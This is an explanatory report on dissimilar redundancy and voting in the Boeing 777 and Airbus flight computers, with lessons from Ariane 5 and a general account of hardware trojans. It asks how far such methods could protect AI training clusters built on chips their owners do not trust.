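# Dissimilar redundancy in avionics and defense systems as a precedent for untrusted AI hardware

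## Redundancy, shared faults and planted circuits

Dissimilar redundancy means doing the same job on several units of different design, so that one design flaw does not defeat them all. Aircraft makers use it in the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces, where a wrong output can be as dangerous as no output. The Boeing 777 uses three different types of processor in these computers. The US defense establishment faced a related problem because it depended on chips it had not made and worried that someone might have altered them. Organizations that train large AI models are in a similar position, since they use chips that other companies design, fabricate or package. Experience from both aviation and defense is relevant to how far anyone could rely on AI hardware they do not trust.

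Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace dissimilar redundancy to Dionysius Lardner's analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers in the early nineteenth century, and date the first electronic versions to the 1970s.

### Voting among three units

The simplest redundant computer uses identical units. Three copies of a circuit receive the same input, and a voter, the part that compares redundant outputs, passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived its basic formula. Let r be the reliability of one unit, meaning the probability that it works throughout some period. The system works if all three units work, which has probability r³, or if exactly two of them do, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). Adding the two gives the reliability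 of the whole:

R = 3r² − 2r³

Suppose each of three units fails with probability 0.001. Two or more then fail with probability about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. Tripling the hardware makes failure more than 300 times rarer.

Voting helps only when each unit is more likely to work than to fail. At r = 0.5 the formula gives R = 0.5, and below that point voting makes the system less reliable than a single unit. The benefit grows quickly as r approaches 1, because the system's failure probability is then roughly proportional to the square of the unit's. Halving the unit's failure probability cuts the system's to about a quarter.

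The voter can fail too, and Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated how this affects reliability. An unprotected computer has a 0.37 probability of running for as long as its average time to failure. Dividing the computer into 67 modules, tripling each one and putting voting circuits between them raised that probability to 0.95, with about 3.2 times the equipment, when each module's voting circuitry was 99.9% reliable. Dividing the machine into more modules improves reliability until each module is about as likely to fail as the voting circuitry that feeds it, after which the extra voters reduce reliability.

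### When one cause defeats every copy

This arithmetic assumes that the three units fail independently. Suppose instead that 1% of unit failures come from a cause that strikes all three at once. That cause occurs with probability 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million, and the voter cannot correct the resulting failure because no correct majority remains. The system's failure probability rises from about 3 in a million to about 13 in a million, with the shared cause accounting for more than three quarters of the total.

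The usual remedies, making units more reliable and adding more of them, reduce the risk from shared faults much less than the risk from independent ones. If the units become ten times more reliable and the shared fraction stays at 1%, the independent part of the risk falls a hundredfold but the shared part only tenfold, so shared causes make up about 97% of what is left. Going from three of the original units to five cuts the independent part to roughly one in 100 million but leaves the shared part at 10 in a million.

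A common-mode fault is one cause that makes several redundant units fail together. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that are shared the beta factor. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975. Shared failures also became a concern in aviation as its hardware improved. Lala and Harper write in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* that by 1994 engineers had dealt with independent hardware faults so successfully that common-mode failures had become the main way for a well-designed redundant computer to fail.

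The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight, on June 4, 1996, because its two inertial units, which measure position and motion, shared a software fault. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other stood by as a spare. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both ran a routine left over from Ariane 4 that had no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, and about 37 seconds into the flight the routine tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The spare shut itself down, and the active unit did the same one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later. The active unit also sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the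 rocket broke up.

Neither unit had suffered a hardware failure. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture in the Ariane program of addressing only random hardware failures. Under that assumption, a unit that detects an error in itself is probably damaged and should be shut down and replaced by the spare. Switching to the spare helps if a solder joint has cracked, but not if the fault is a programming mistake, because the spare has the same mistake. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) states the general rule that identical copies of software with identical inputs offer no protection against a common-mode failure of that software. It also describes a case in British air traffic control, where a primary server shut down after hitting a latent software fault, and its backup, which ran the same software, then shut down too. The outage affected up to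 1,900 flights.

### Why designers turned to dissimilar units

Some shared causes of failure are physical, such as lightning, heat, leaking fluid or the loss of a common power supply. Designers can deal with many of these by shielding the units and placing them apart. Separation doesn't protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) gives this as the reason for dissimilar redundancy, in which different computers calculate outputs that should be identical, so a flaw in one design shows up as a disagreement. It cites a widely used microprocessor that had a design error in its floating-point unit, the part that handles fractional numbers. Three copies of that chip would have produced the same wrong answer.

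A system can be dissimilar in only some respects. Lala and Harper describe the Space Shuttle as having four primary computers and a fifth that used the same type of hardware but ran separately written software, in case an error disabled the other four. This protected against a mistake in the primary software but not against one in the processor.

Ariane 5 also shows a limit of dissimilar redundancy. A second team writing its own software for the spare unit might have avoided the overflow, but it would have worked from the same specification. That specification required the processor to stop on any error of this kind, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. Dissimilar units help only to the extent that their flaws differ, and experiments have found that separately written programs share more flaws than they would if those flaws were independent.

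### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation needs all this care because its safety target is so strict. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classes a failure condition as "catastrophic" if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", with an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

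The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airplane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same limit from the size of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic conditions and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, the limit for each condition is about one in a billion per hour. Recent fleets are far larger, but the limit has stayed the same.

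The target applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. Nobody can confirm it by testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers have to argue from analysis, simulation and proof instead, and the argument is only as reliable as its assumptions about independence.

The formula for three units shows how much the result depends on those assumptions. To keep the chance of two of the three units failing on a one-hour flight to one in a billion, each unit must fail on no more than about 18 flights in a million. At that rate, if more than about one unit failure in 18,000 had a shared cause, shared-cause failures alone would exceed the one-in-a-billion limit.

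The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. Its guidance treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so three identical computers failing from a shared design error count as one failure. The underlying regulation, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), also limits combinations of two failures when either could go undetected for more than one flight.

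### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip, designed to go undetected. *Diversity for Microelectronics Lifecycle Security* (Hamlet, Mayo and colleagues, 2018), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes two usual parts, a trigger that activates the trojan and a payload that does the harm. A trigger may respond to a particular input, a sequence of events inside the chip, or the passage of time. Engineers call the time-triggered kind a time bomb. Some trojans have no trigger and are always on.

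Ordinary testing is very unlikely to expose a trojan with a rare trigger. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tried a billion random values every second for a year would have less than one chance in 500 of hitting it. The physical change to the chip can also be tiny. Hamlet and colleagues note that some trojans add no circuitry and only slightly alter the chemical doping of existing transistors or the shape of wires.

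A trojan can enter a chip at most stages of its design and manufacture. A designer can write one into the design files. A design tool, the software that turns a written description into a network of logic gates, can insert one without the designer's knowledge. Chip companies also buy ready-made circuit blocks from other firms, and Hamlet and colleagues warn that even otherwise trusted design processes use these blocks and commercial tools. The factory can alter the chip's layout before printing it. During packaging, which mounts the finished silicon and connects it to the outside world, someone could swap one piece of silicon for another or add an extra one.

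The point of entry affects how many chips carry the trojan. A trojan in a design file ends up in every chip made from that file, so Hamlet and colleagues compare it to a common-mode fault. Someone at a packaging plant could instead target a single customer's shipment.

A trojan's payload can do three broad kinds of harm. It can produce wrong results, for example by inverting a signal used in a calculation. It can leak data, such as an encryption key, through a side channel like the chip's temperature or power consumption. It can also shut the chip down, so a trojan could trigger on command the kind of shutdown that disabled both of Ariane 5's inertial units by accident.

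### From the cockpit to the training cluster

A large AI training cluster contains many thousands of accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic of training. Its servers also contain general-purpose host processors, which load data and hand out work, and network chips, which connect the servers. Training proceeds in synchronized steps. In each step, every accelerator works on its own share of the training examples or its own part of the model and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The accelerators then combine their results over the network and update the parameters before the next step begins. One wrong number can therefore spread through the whole model, and one stopped chip can hold up all the others. A voter would usually have no matching results to compare, because although the cluster has thousands of identical chips, two of them rarely perform the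 same calculation on the same data.

Engineers disagree about how much of the aviation method carries over to planted faults. Hamlet and colleagues treat any departure from correct behavior as a fault, whether natural, accidental or malicious, and infer that diversity should work against some trojans. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Reliability and Security* (2004) summarizes the more skeptical view of the security researcher Crispin Cowan, who held that redundancy can handle random faults but that flaws attackers bring about need other protections. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) take a middle position. They defend the use of probability in security and find that some basic results from reliability modeling apply there.

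The aviation numbers cannot be applied unchanged to planted circuits. Hitt and Mulcare's classification of common-mode faults covers only unintentional ones, and the FAA reserves its probabilities for hazards that are "statistically controllable". Accidental faults have a rate because nobody chooses them, but an attacker who has altered the design file behind three identical units can trigger all of them at once, and the voter will output their unanimous wrong answer. The 0.001 and 1% in the earlier example therefore cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

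Dissimilar units make the attack harder because the attacker has to corrupt two designs and make both give the same wrong answer. But the attacker can also wait until one of the three units is out for repair, when a single corrupted unit is enough to deny the voter a majority. The central question for AI hardware is how much of the protection dissimilar units give against accidents remains when an attacker chooses when and where the fault occurs.

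## How the Boeing 777's flight computers compute and vote

The Boeing 777, which entered passenger service in June 1995, was the first Boeing airliner with fly-by-wire primary controls, in which electrical signals instead of steel cables carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Three Primary Flight Computers calculate how far each control surface should move. Each computer, called a channel, has three processors, called lanes, so nine processors work on every command. Some of the redundant parts differ from one another by design and others are identical, so the airplane's protection against a design flaw depends on which part contains it.

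Yeh (1998), who worked at Boeing, describes triple redundancy as central to the aircraft's fly-by-wire system in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*. The 777 has three sets each of computing hardware, electrical supplies, hydraulic supplies and communication paths. Yeh says engineers can rely on redundant hardware only if faults stay contained, and lists common-mode faults and dissimilarity among the issues the design had to address.

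### From the column to the elevator

A mechanical link joins the captain's and first officer's control columns, so the two pilots can't send conflicting commands. When a pilot pulls back on the column to raise the nose, sensors called transducers convert the movement into electrical signals and pass them to four Actuator Control Electronics units. These units digitize the column's position and send it to the flight computers. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), written from inside Boeing, describes the four units as identical and mainly analog.

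The number travels over three data buses, shared cables that many units can send and receive on. The buses follow the ARINC 629 standard. Under the previous standard, each computer needed a separate one-way wire to every other computer it sent data to, according to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995). Tröger's university lecture slides, *Dependable Systems* (2010), describe the three buses as unsynchronized and physically and electrically isolated from one another.

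At low speed, the flight computers turn a given pull on the column into a given rate of pitch. At high speed, they turn it into a given load factor, the acceleration that people on board feel. The elevator angle this requires depends on the airplane's speed and current motion, so the computers also need measurements from other units. They then add any automatic commands, such as the small rudder movements that damp the tail's side-to-side swing.

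The resulting command goes back over the buses to the Actuator Control Electronics, which convert it into an analog signal for each hydraulic actuator. Two actuators move each elevator. Transducers measure the surface's position, and the electronics send it back to the flight computers. If one of the elevator's actuators fails, its control unit lets it move freely enough for the other to keep moving the surface. If both fail, they lock the elevator in place to prevent flutter.

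Boeing also protected this path against physical damage. Three power systems serve only the flight controls. Two dedicated generators on each engine feed them, and the backups include batteries and a small wind-driven turbine. According to Tröger, the designers separated the wiring and divided critical equipment into left, center and right groups so that a lightning strike or debris would be less likely to disable all three.

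### Three lanes in each computer

The three lanes inside a flight computer calculate the same control laws at the same time. One is the command lane, which transmits the computer's output, and the other two monitor it. The lanes compare their results, and if one produces a wrong output, the other two mark it as failed. The computer then keeps running on the remaining two.

Tröger names the three processors as the Intel 80486, the Motorola 68040 and the AMD 29050. The programmers wrote in Ada, a language common in military systems, and each lane's software came from a different compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular processor. A design error in the Intel chip or an error in its compiler should therefore affect only one lane in each computer.

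Bartley, however, calls the lanes "identical" and counts "nine identical computing channels". The two descriptions are compatible if Bartley means that the lanes do the same job and are interchangeable when counting spares, which is how that passage uses them. Tröger's account is second-hand, but it fits Yeh's mention of dissimilarity as a design issue. It also matches *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, a newsgroup message sent from Lockheed soon after the airplane entered service, in which Garlington (1996) recalled conference material describing one source code compiled with three compilers for three kinds of processor. The Seattle Times mentions compilers for only two processors, from Intel and Motorola, but its article covers the 777 as a whole and gives no list for the flight computers.

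Because Boeing mixed the processor types inside each computer, a flaw in the Motorola design would disable one lane in each and leave three working computers with two lanes apiece. If Boeing had instead given each computer its own processor type, the same flaw would have disabled a whole computer. The remaining two could have detected a disagreement between themselves but couldn't have settled it by voting. The three computers are also interchangeable, so an airline can stock a single kind of spare.

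The same arrangement would help against a trojan in one of the processors. Suppose someone had altered the Motorola chip's design so that it gave wrong results on a chosen date. Every 777 would have three corrupted lanes, but in each computer the Intel and AMD lanes would agree and shut the Motorola lane out.

The protection is weaker if other equipment uses the same chip. The 777's Airplane Information Management System, a central computer that handles navigation, displays and much of the airplane's data traffic, also used the AMD 29050. Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003) explains that this system ran its 29050s in pairs and compared everything going in and out of the two chips. This exposes a random failure in one chip but not a design error, which both share. Boeing kept the flight computers separate from this system, but some of their data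 passes through it. A flaw in the 29050 could therefore have disabled one lane in each flight computer and corrupted some of the information reaching the other two lanes.

The original 777 used these processors. Aviation Today reported in 2003 that newly built 777s would get new flight computers, starting with the 777-200ER.

### The middle of three commands

The comparison between lanes catches faults inside one computer. The three computers then compare their commands with one another, in three steps:

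1. The command lane in each computer puts its proposed command for an actuator on the bus assigned to that computer.
2. Each computer reads the other two proposals and selects the middle value of the three.
3. Each computer transmits the value it selected, and the Actuator Control Electronics use it to move the surface.

Suppose the left, center and right computers propose elevator angles of 4.1, 4.2 and 19.0 degrees. Each computer selects 4.2, so the right computer's error has no effect on the elevator. Averaging the three proposals would have given 9.1 degrees, more than double the correct angle. The table shows the results for this and other invented sets of proposals, in degrees. The correct angle is about 4.2 in every case.

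| Left | Center | Right | Selected | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | All three work |
| 4.1 | 4.2 | 19.0 | 4.2 | Right is far too high |
| 4.1 | 4.2 | −15.0 | 4.1 | Right is far too low |
| 4.1 | 19.0 | −15.0 | 4.1 | Center and right fail in opposite directions |
| 4.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | Center and right share a fault |

As long as two computers are right, the selected value stays within the range of their answers. If they propose 4.1 and 4.2 degrees, a third computer under an attacker's control can output any number and still move the result by no more than 0.1 degrees. The method can also work when two computers are wrong, if one is too high and the other too low, but it fails when both are wrong in the same direction, which a shared design flaw would tend to cause.

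The 777 selects the middle value of its computers' commands. This differs from a majority vote, although The Seattle Times summarized the rule as "the majority rules". A majority vote needs at least two matching answers. The 777's computers read unsynchronized buses, so while the column is moving they can work from slightly different readings, and three healthy computers may produce three slightly different commands. Those commands still have a middle value, even if no two are equal.

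Selecting the middle value doesn't require a tolerance (the largest difference that counts as agreement), but deciding that a unit has failed does. Bartley gives the example of the 777's three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. If two read about 200 feet and the third reads 500, the flight computers use the middle reading and discard the faulty one. If the two remaining readings later differ by more than a preset tolerance, the computers can't determine which is right, so they discard both, and the functions that depend on radio height must work without it.

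Manufacturers publish little about such settings. Feldstein (2004), in *Development of a Fault Tolerant Flight Control System*, built a small triple-redundant flight controller from off-the-shelf boards after finding that the literature had too little detail to reproduce a real one, even at reduced scale. Feldstein attributed this mainly to companies protecting their designs from competitors. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to calculate how large an error could pass without triggering an alarm.

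Each of the 777's three flight computers makes its own selection, so there is no single voter between the computers and the control surfaces. Within each computer, monitoring lanes check the command lane that transmits the result. According to Tröger, hardware logic between the lanes can block a faulty one. A failure in one computer's selection step therefore affects one of three outputs, whereas a fault in a single voter could corrupt the output of the whole system.

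### Receiving on three buses and sending on one

Each flight computer can transmit on only one of the three buses, so if it fails and floods that bus with meaningless data, the other two remain usable. The computers can exchange proposals because every lane receives data from all three buses.

The rule has a second benefit. A computer sends its proposal once, over one shared bus, so the other two should receive the same number. If it had a separate wire to each, it could more easily send them different numbers, a failure called a Byzantine fault. Bartley says the exchange ensures that the Actuator Control Electronics receive identical commands from all three computers, but that is true only if all three selected from the same set of proposals.

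Separate buses don't protect against a problem that all the computers share. The Seattle Times reported that, at one point in development, Boeing could not keep all three flight computers running together without crashing the ARINC 629 databus. One computer could fly the airplane, but without the other two there was no safety margin. In the spring of 1994, shortly before the first flight in June, the manufacturer still could not get all three to start up together and keep running for long.

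### Direct mode

The flight control system has three operating modes. In normal mode, the flight computers provide all their functions, including protections that discourage the pilot from stalling or banking too steeply. The computers switch to secondary mode if they lose too much of the information they need, such as all airspeed data. In secondary mode, they still calculate commands, but with fewer functions and without these protections.

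In direct mode, the Actuator Control Electronics ignore the flight computers' commands and move the control surfaces according to the pilot's inputs, which they read directly. The system enters this mode automatically if all three flight computers fail, all three flight control buses are lost, or certain failures occur in the Actuator Control Electronics. The pilot can also select it with a switch on the overhead panel. Bartley says the airplane then handles much as it does in secondary mode.

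This provides protection that more flight computers of the same kind could not. The path from the column to the elevator no longer depends on the three processor types, their compilers or the program they run, and instead uses simpler, mainly analog equipment. If a mistake stopped all nine lanes, the pilot would lose some automatic help but could still control the airplane.

The weak point is the decision to switch. The system can detect when all three computers fail, but not when all three agree on a wrong command, because that looks like normal operation. A pilot then has to notice that the airplane is behaving strangely, suspect the computers and use the switch, and during a landing there may not be time. A trojan that made the computers agree on a wrong elevator angle would therefore be more dangerous to a 777 than one that shut them down.

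Boeing's policy is to leave the final say to the pilot. If a pilot rolls the airplane toward too steep a bank, the control wheel becomes heavier, but the pilot can push through the resistance. In normal mode, even a command that overrides a protection still passes through the flight computers, so only direct mode gives the pilot a way around a corrupted computer.

Direct mode, like the normal and secondary modes, depends on four Actuator Control Electronics units of the same design. A flaw that disabled all four would disable every fly-by-wire surface. Boeing kept a mechanical connection from the cockpit to two spoiler panels on the wings and to the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The Seattle Times describes this as enough for the pilot to glide straight and level until the electrical system restarts.

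### Taking off with failed lanes

Airlines can fly the 777 with some of its computing hardware not working. According to Bartley, they can fly it for up to ten days with two of the nine lanes failed, provided the two are in different computers, and for up to one day with an entire flight computer failed.

Siewiorek and Narasimhan note in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications* that an aircraft may fly several more legs before reaching a depot with the right spare part. If every lane had to work before takeoff, the extra lanes would cause more delays, because a failure is more likely among nine processors than in one.

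An airplane flying under these limits has lost some of its ability to vote. A computer with two lanes left can detect that they disagree, but it can't tell which one is faulty. The loss also weakens the protection that dissimilar processors provide. Suppose the Intel lane has failed in two of the computers and a design flaw then appears in the AMD chip. In those two computers, the AMD and Motorola lanes would disagree, with no third lane to decide between them. Only the third computer would still have a majority.

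With one computer out, only two commands remain, so there is no middle value. If each computer fails on about 18 one-hour flights in a million, as calculated earlier, the chance that one of the remaining two fails during such a flight is about 36 in a million. This risk helps explain why the limit is a single day, although a second failure would not necessarily endanger the airplane. The lanes inside each computer can still show which computer is faulty, and direct mode is available if both fail.

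These time limits work because accidental failures happen at random times, so an airplane that spends one day in a weakened state is exposed to only one day's worth of them in that state. An attacker can wait for such a day, so a short limit reduces the number of opportunities to attack but doesn't make any one of them less dangerous.

### How three programs became one

The Seattle Times reported that Boeing originally went beyond using different processors and compilers by assigning three separate teams at GEC-Avionics, the British manufacturer of the flight computers, to write the control software. The newspaper called this standard practice.

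Boeing eventually dropped this plan and had one team write a single program for all three computers. An unnamed source close to GEC-Avionics told the newspaper that the teams had kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification, which slowed the work. Garlington's recollection of one source code supports the change to a single program, but not the source's explanation for it. Accounts that credit the 777 with three independently written programs therefore describe the original plan, not the airplane that went into service.

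The three teams' questions about the same document suggest that parts of it were unclear, and one team working alone may misread those parts without anyone noticing. Tröger lists requirement errors and misunderstandings first among the design errors that Boeing's experience showed to be most likely. The three programs Boeing gave up would have given some protection against misunderstandings but, as with Ariane 5, little against wrong requirements. Garlington doubted that separately written code helped much anyway, and cited experimental work on the subject.

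Even one program was hard to finish. Tröger puts it at 132,000 lines of Ada, and the Seattle Times reported that the final version arrived in April 1995, 11 months late and about four weeks before Boeing delivered the first airplane. Ron Pehrson, Boeing's manager of embedded software engineering, wrote that compiler problems had hampered development in some parts of the 777 program, according to Christiaanse, a consultant. Dissimilar compilers reduce the risk that one compiler's bug will affect every lane, but programmers then have to get three compilers working.

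Early test flights exposed a kind of mistake that different processors can't catch. The flight computers compared the rudder's measured position with the commanded position, and were programmed to shut the rudder down if the two differed too much. On several flights the rudder appeared to have moved about 2 degrees further than commanded, and the computers shut off all rudder control. A source on the program told The Seattle Times that the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex when the rudder moved.

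The processors had correctly run a program based on a wrong assumption. Intel, Motorola and AMD chips would all compute the same result from the same tolerance, so the results would match across both lanes and computers. The programmers widened the tolerance, which stopped the false alarms but also meant that a real rudder error had to be larger before the computers would react.

The original 777 had dissimilar processors and compilers in the three lanes of each flight computer. But the three computers were the same product from the same maker, and all nine lanes ran software from the same source code, written to the same specification. The four Actuator Control Electronics units shared a design, and so did the three data buses. During development, an early version of one of the bus chips overheated and stopped transmitting. The computers also relied on common sources of flight data, and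 in 2005 bad acceleration data contributed to an in-flight upset of a 777.

Because Boeing used a single program, the case for the software's safety depended heavily on how carefully GEC-Avionics had written and tested it. Just before the 777 entered service, the British magazine Computer Weekly reported that some leading European software-safety experts wanted a detailed review of the program first. Mike DeWalt, the FAA's top software expert, told The Seattle Times that the developers had followed the agency's procedures, but that he could not say the software was safe.

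## How Airbus pairs command and monitor computers

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, seven years before the 777, with electrical control of all its control surfaces. Each of its five main flight control computers has two lanes. One lane commands the surfaces, and the other repeats the calculation to check it. If their results differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Airbus has kept this command/monitor pair ever since, but it has changed which parts differ from one another, and therefore which shared faults the airplane can survive.

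### Two lanes and a comparison

Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, describe each computer as effectively two independent computers placed side by side. Each lane has its own processor, memory, power supply and software. They sit next to each other only to make maintenance easier. The pair works as follows:

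1. Both lanes read the pilot's stick and the airplane's motion, and each calculates where the control surface should be.
2. The command lane sends its result to the actuator.
3. The lanes compare their results with each other. The monitor lane also compares the surface's actual position with the position it calculated, which can expose a fault in the actuator.
4. If a difference exceeds the tolerance and lasts for a set confirmation time, the lane that detected it opens relays and cuts the computer off from the outside.
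5. The computer's "healthy" signal stops, and a standby computer takes over almost at once.

On the A340-600, a primary computer called PRIM1 normally controls pitch. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that if PRIM1 or one of its actuators fails, PRIM2 takes over with different actuators on different hydraulic circuits. Two secondary computers are next in line. Any one of the four can control the airplane, and three would have been enough to meet the safety targets. Airbus added the fourth so that airlines could take off with one computer failed.

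A monitor lane that can no longer flag a fault looks the same as a healthy one when there is no fault to flag. Airbus computers therefore test themselves whenever the airplane is powered up, which happens at least once a day. This limits how long an accidental failure can stay hidden, but a trojan that disabled the comparison only in flight would pass the test.

### Detection without a vote

An Airbus pair, like a 777 computer that is down to two lanes, can detect an error but can't tell which lane made it. It has no third lane to outvote the faulty one, so the whole computer has to shut down, including its healthy lane, and another pair takes over.

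With this pairing, the actuators need no voter. A computer that is still transmitting has passed its own check, so an actuator can follow one computer at a time.

Using pairs takes only modestly more hardware than voting. Suppose each lane fails on about 18 one-hour flights in a million, the rate used earlier for each of the three voting units. A pair stops if either lane fails, so it stops on about 36 flights in a million. If failures are independent, two pairs both stop on about 1.3 flights in a billion, close to the one in a billion for three voting units. Three pairs all stop on about 5 flights in 100 trillion. With five computers on board, independent failures are therefore very unlikely to stop them all, and shared faults become the main concern.

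An attacker can shut the computer down by corrupting one lane. Making it send a wrong command is harder, because the attacker has to corrupt both lanes in matching ways or find a fault that both already share.

### The A320's two computer families

The A320's five computers belong to two families. Two Elevator Aileron Computers (ELACs) normally control pitch and roll, and three Spoiler Elevator Computers (SECs) control the spoilers and can take over the elevators. The French electronics company Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the Motorola 68010 processor. Another French company, SFENA, worked with Aerospatiale on the SECs, which use the Intel 80186.

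The families also differ in internal layout and functional specification. The ELACs run the elaborate control laws, which account for how the airplane is responding. The SECs have simpler laws and fewer functions, which Traverse and colleagues consider more robust. Each lane in each family has its own software, so the airplane carries four software packages, although Briere and colleagues point out that one would have been enough to do the job.

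Both equipment makers have since become part of Thales, according to *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016), a set of slides by the Boeing engineer who described the 777's design. Separate teams created the original designs, but someone with access to one company's update process might now be able to reach both families of computers.

### From the A330 to the A350

Later Airbus models call the two families primary (PRIM) and secondary (SEC) computers. The processors in this table come from Yeh's slides.

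| Model | Primary computers | Secondary computers |
|---|---|---|
| A320 | 2 ELACs, Motorola 68010 | 3 SECs, Intel 80186 |
| A330/A340 | 3 PRIMs, Intel 80386 | 2 SECs, Intel 80286 |
| A340-500/600 | 3 PRIMs, Intel 486 DX4 | 3 SECs, Sharc |
| A380 | 3 PRIMs, PowerPC 755 | 3 SECs, Sharc |
| A350 | 3 PRIMs, processor not known | 3 SECs, processor not known |

After the A320, Airbus set up its own group to make the computers, so the two families no longer came from different makers. The processors also became more alike on the A330 and A340, which used the Intel 80286 and 80386. These are successive generations of one line, so a design error could have passed from the older chip to the newer one. The A340-500/600 made the processors less alike again by using the Sharc, a signal-processing chip, in its secondary computers.

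Airbus made up for some of the lost variety by producing the software in different ways. On the A330 and A340, a tool generated much of the primary computers' code from the specification, while programmers wrote the secondary computers' code by hand. The command and monitor lanes also used different languages. Yeh lists assembler (a notation close to the processor's own instructions) for the command lanes of both sets of computers, PL/M for the primary computers' monitor lanes, and Pascal for the secondary computers' monitor lanes.

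Accounts differ on how the A380's code was written. Yeh reports that in both computer families, the command lanes were coded automatically and the monitor lanes by hand. Traverse and colleagues, of Airbus, say that the two families used different automatic coding tools, and that since the A340-600 such tools had produced a significant part of the code in both. The accounts could both be right if the tools were used only for the command lanes, but neither Yeh nor Traverse and colleagues say so.

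### What each difference guards against

Briere and colleagues explain that using different software in a pair's command and monitor lanes reduces the risk that both will make the same error and drive a control surface to the wrong position. They add that using different computer families reduces the risk that one error will shut down every computer.

The choice of processors helps mainly with the second risk. According to Traverse and colleagues, the two lanes of a computer have basically the same hardware design. If a flaw in the Motorola 68010 made both lanes of an ELAC miscalculate in the same way, the lanes would agree, the ELAC would keep transmitting, and the SECs with their Intel chips would have no signal to take over. The different software might prevent this by using the chip differently in each lane, so that only one lane triggered the flaw. Airbus's arrangement is better at surviving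 a flaw that stops a chip than one that makes it give wrong answers while it keeps running.

Different languages and coding tools protect against translation errors, as the 777's three compilers do. A bug in an automatic coding tool can put the same mistake into every program it produces. A programmer working by hand makes more mistakes, but they are less likely to match the tool's. For the A340's primary computers, Airbus used one automatic tool with two code translators, one for each lane. This protects against a bug in one translator, but not against a bug in the parts of the tool that both translators share.

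Separate suppliers bring different design habits and may also choose different components. But as the number of component makers fell, Airbus found it increasingly likely that two teams choosing independently would pick some of the same parts. The teams now agree in advance to use different ones, which Traverse and colleagues describe as a move from "random" to managed dissimilarity. This agreement requires the teams to talk to each other, which makes them less independent.

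Two in-service incidents support the use of two families of computers. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs shut down in the heat, because a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the full specified temperature range. On one A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component locked up all three primary computers until they were reset. Neither incident involved a software error. Traverse and colleagues compare these incidents with more than 40 million flight hours on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft, so the second family had rarely been needed. On these two flights, however, another computer of the same kind would probably not have helped.

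Physical separation protects against hazards that can disable computers of any design, such as debris from a burst engine. Airbus puts the A320's computers in three places, and runs some actuator wiring under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo compartment. Monitoring wires take different routes from command wires. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, an earlier set of slides by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004), shows each primary computer grouped with a secondary one, so losing one group still leaves computers of both kinds. Newer designs still face such hazards. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025) followed a report that hydraulic fluid had reached an electronic card in an A350's flight control remote module, and that the airplane had lost control of an outboard aileron.

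None of this protects a pair against a mistake in the requirements that both lanes follow. Hübener, Luckner and Weber, in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, call such a mistake a potential single point of failure, and say that nearly all serious incidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. They propose a monitor with its own, much simpler requirements. One of its 24 checks raises an alarm if the pilot asks for more than half of full roll and the airplane rolls at less than 3.4 degrees per second. The monitor is a trusted checker, a small, well-understood component that verifies a larger one. It checks whether the airplane's behavior is plausible, without recalculating the right answer.

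### Choosing the tolerance

Healthy lanes, like the 777's computers, work from slightly different readings. Sensor errors and imperfectly aligned parts add to the difference between their results. The tolerance must be wide enough to allow for these differences and narrow enough that the airplane can withstand any error that falls within it.

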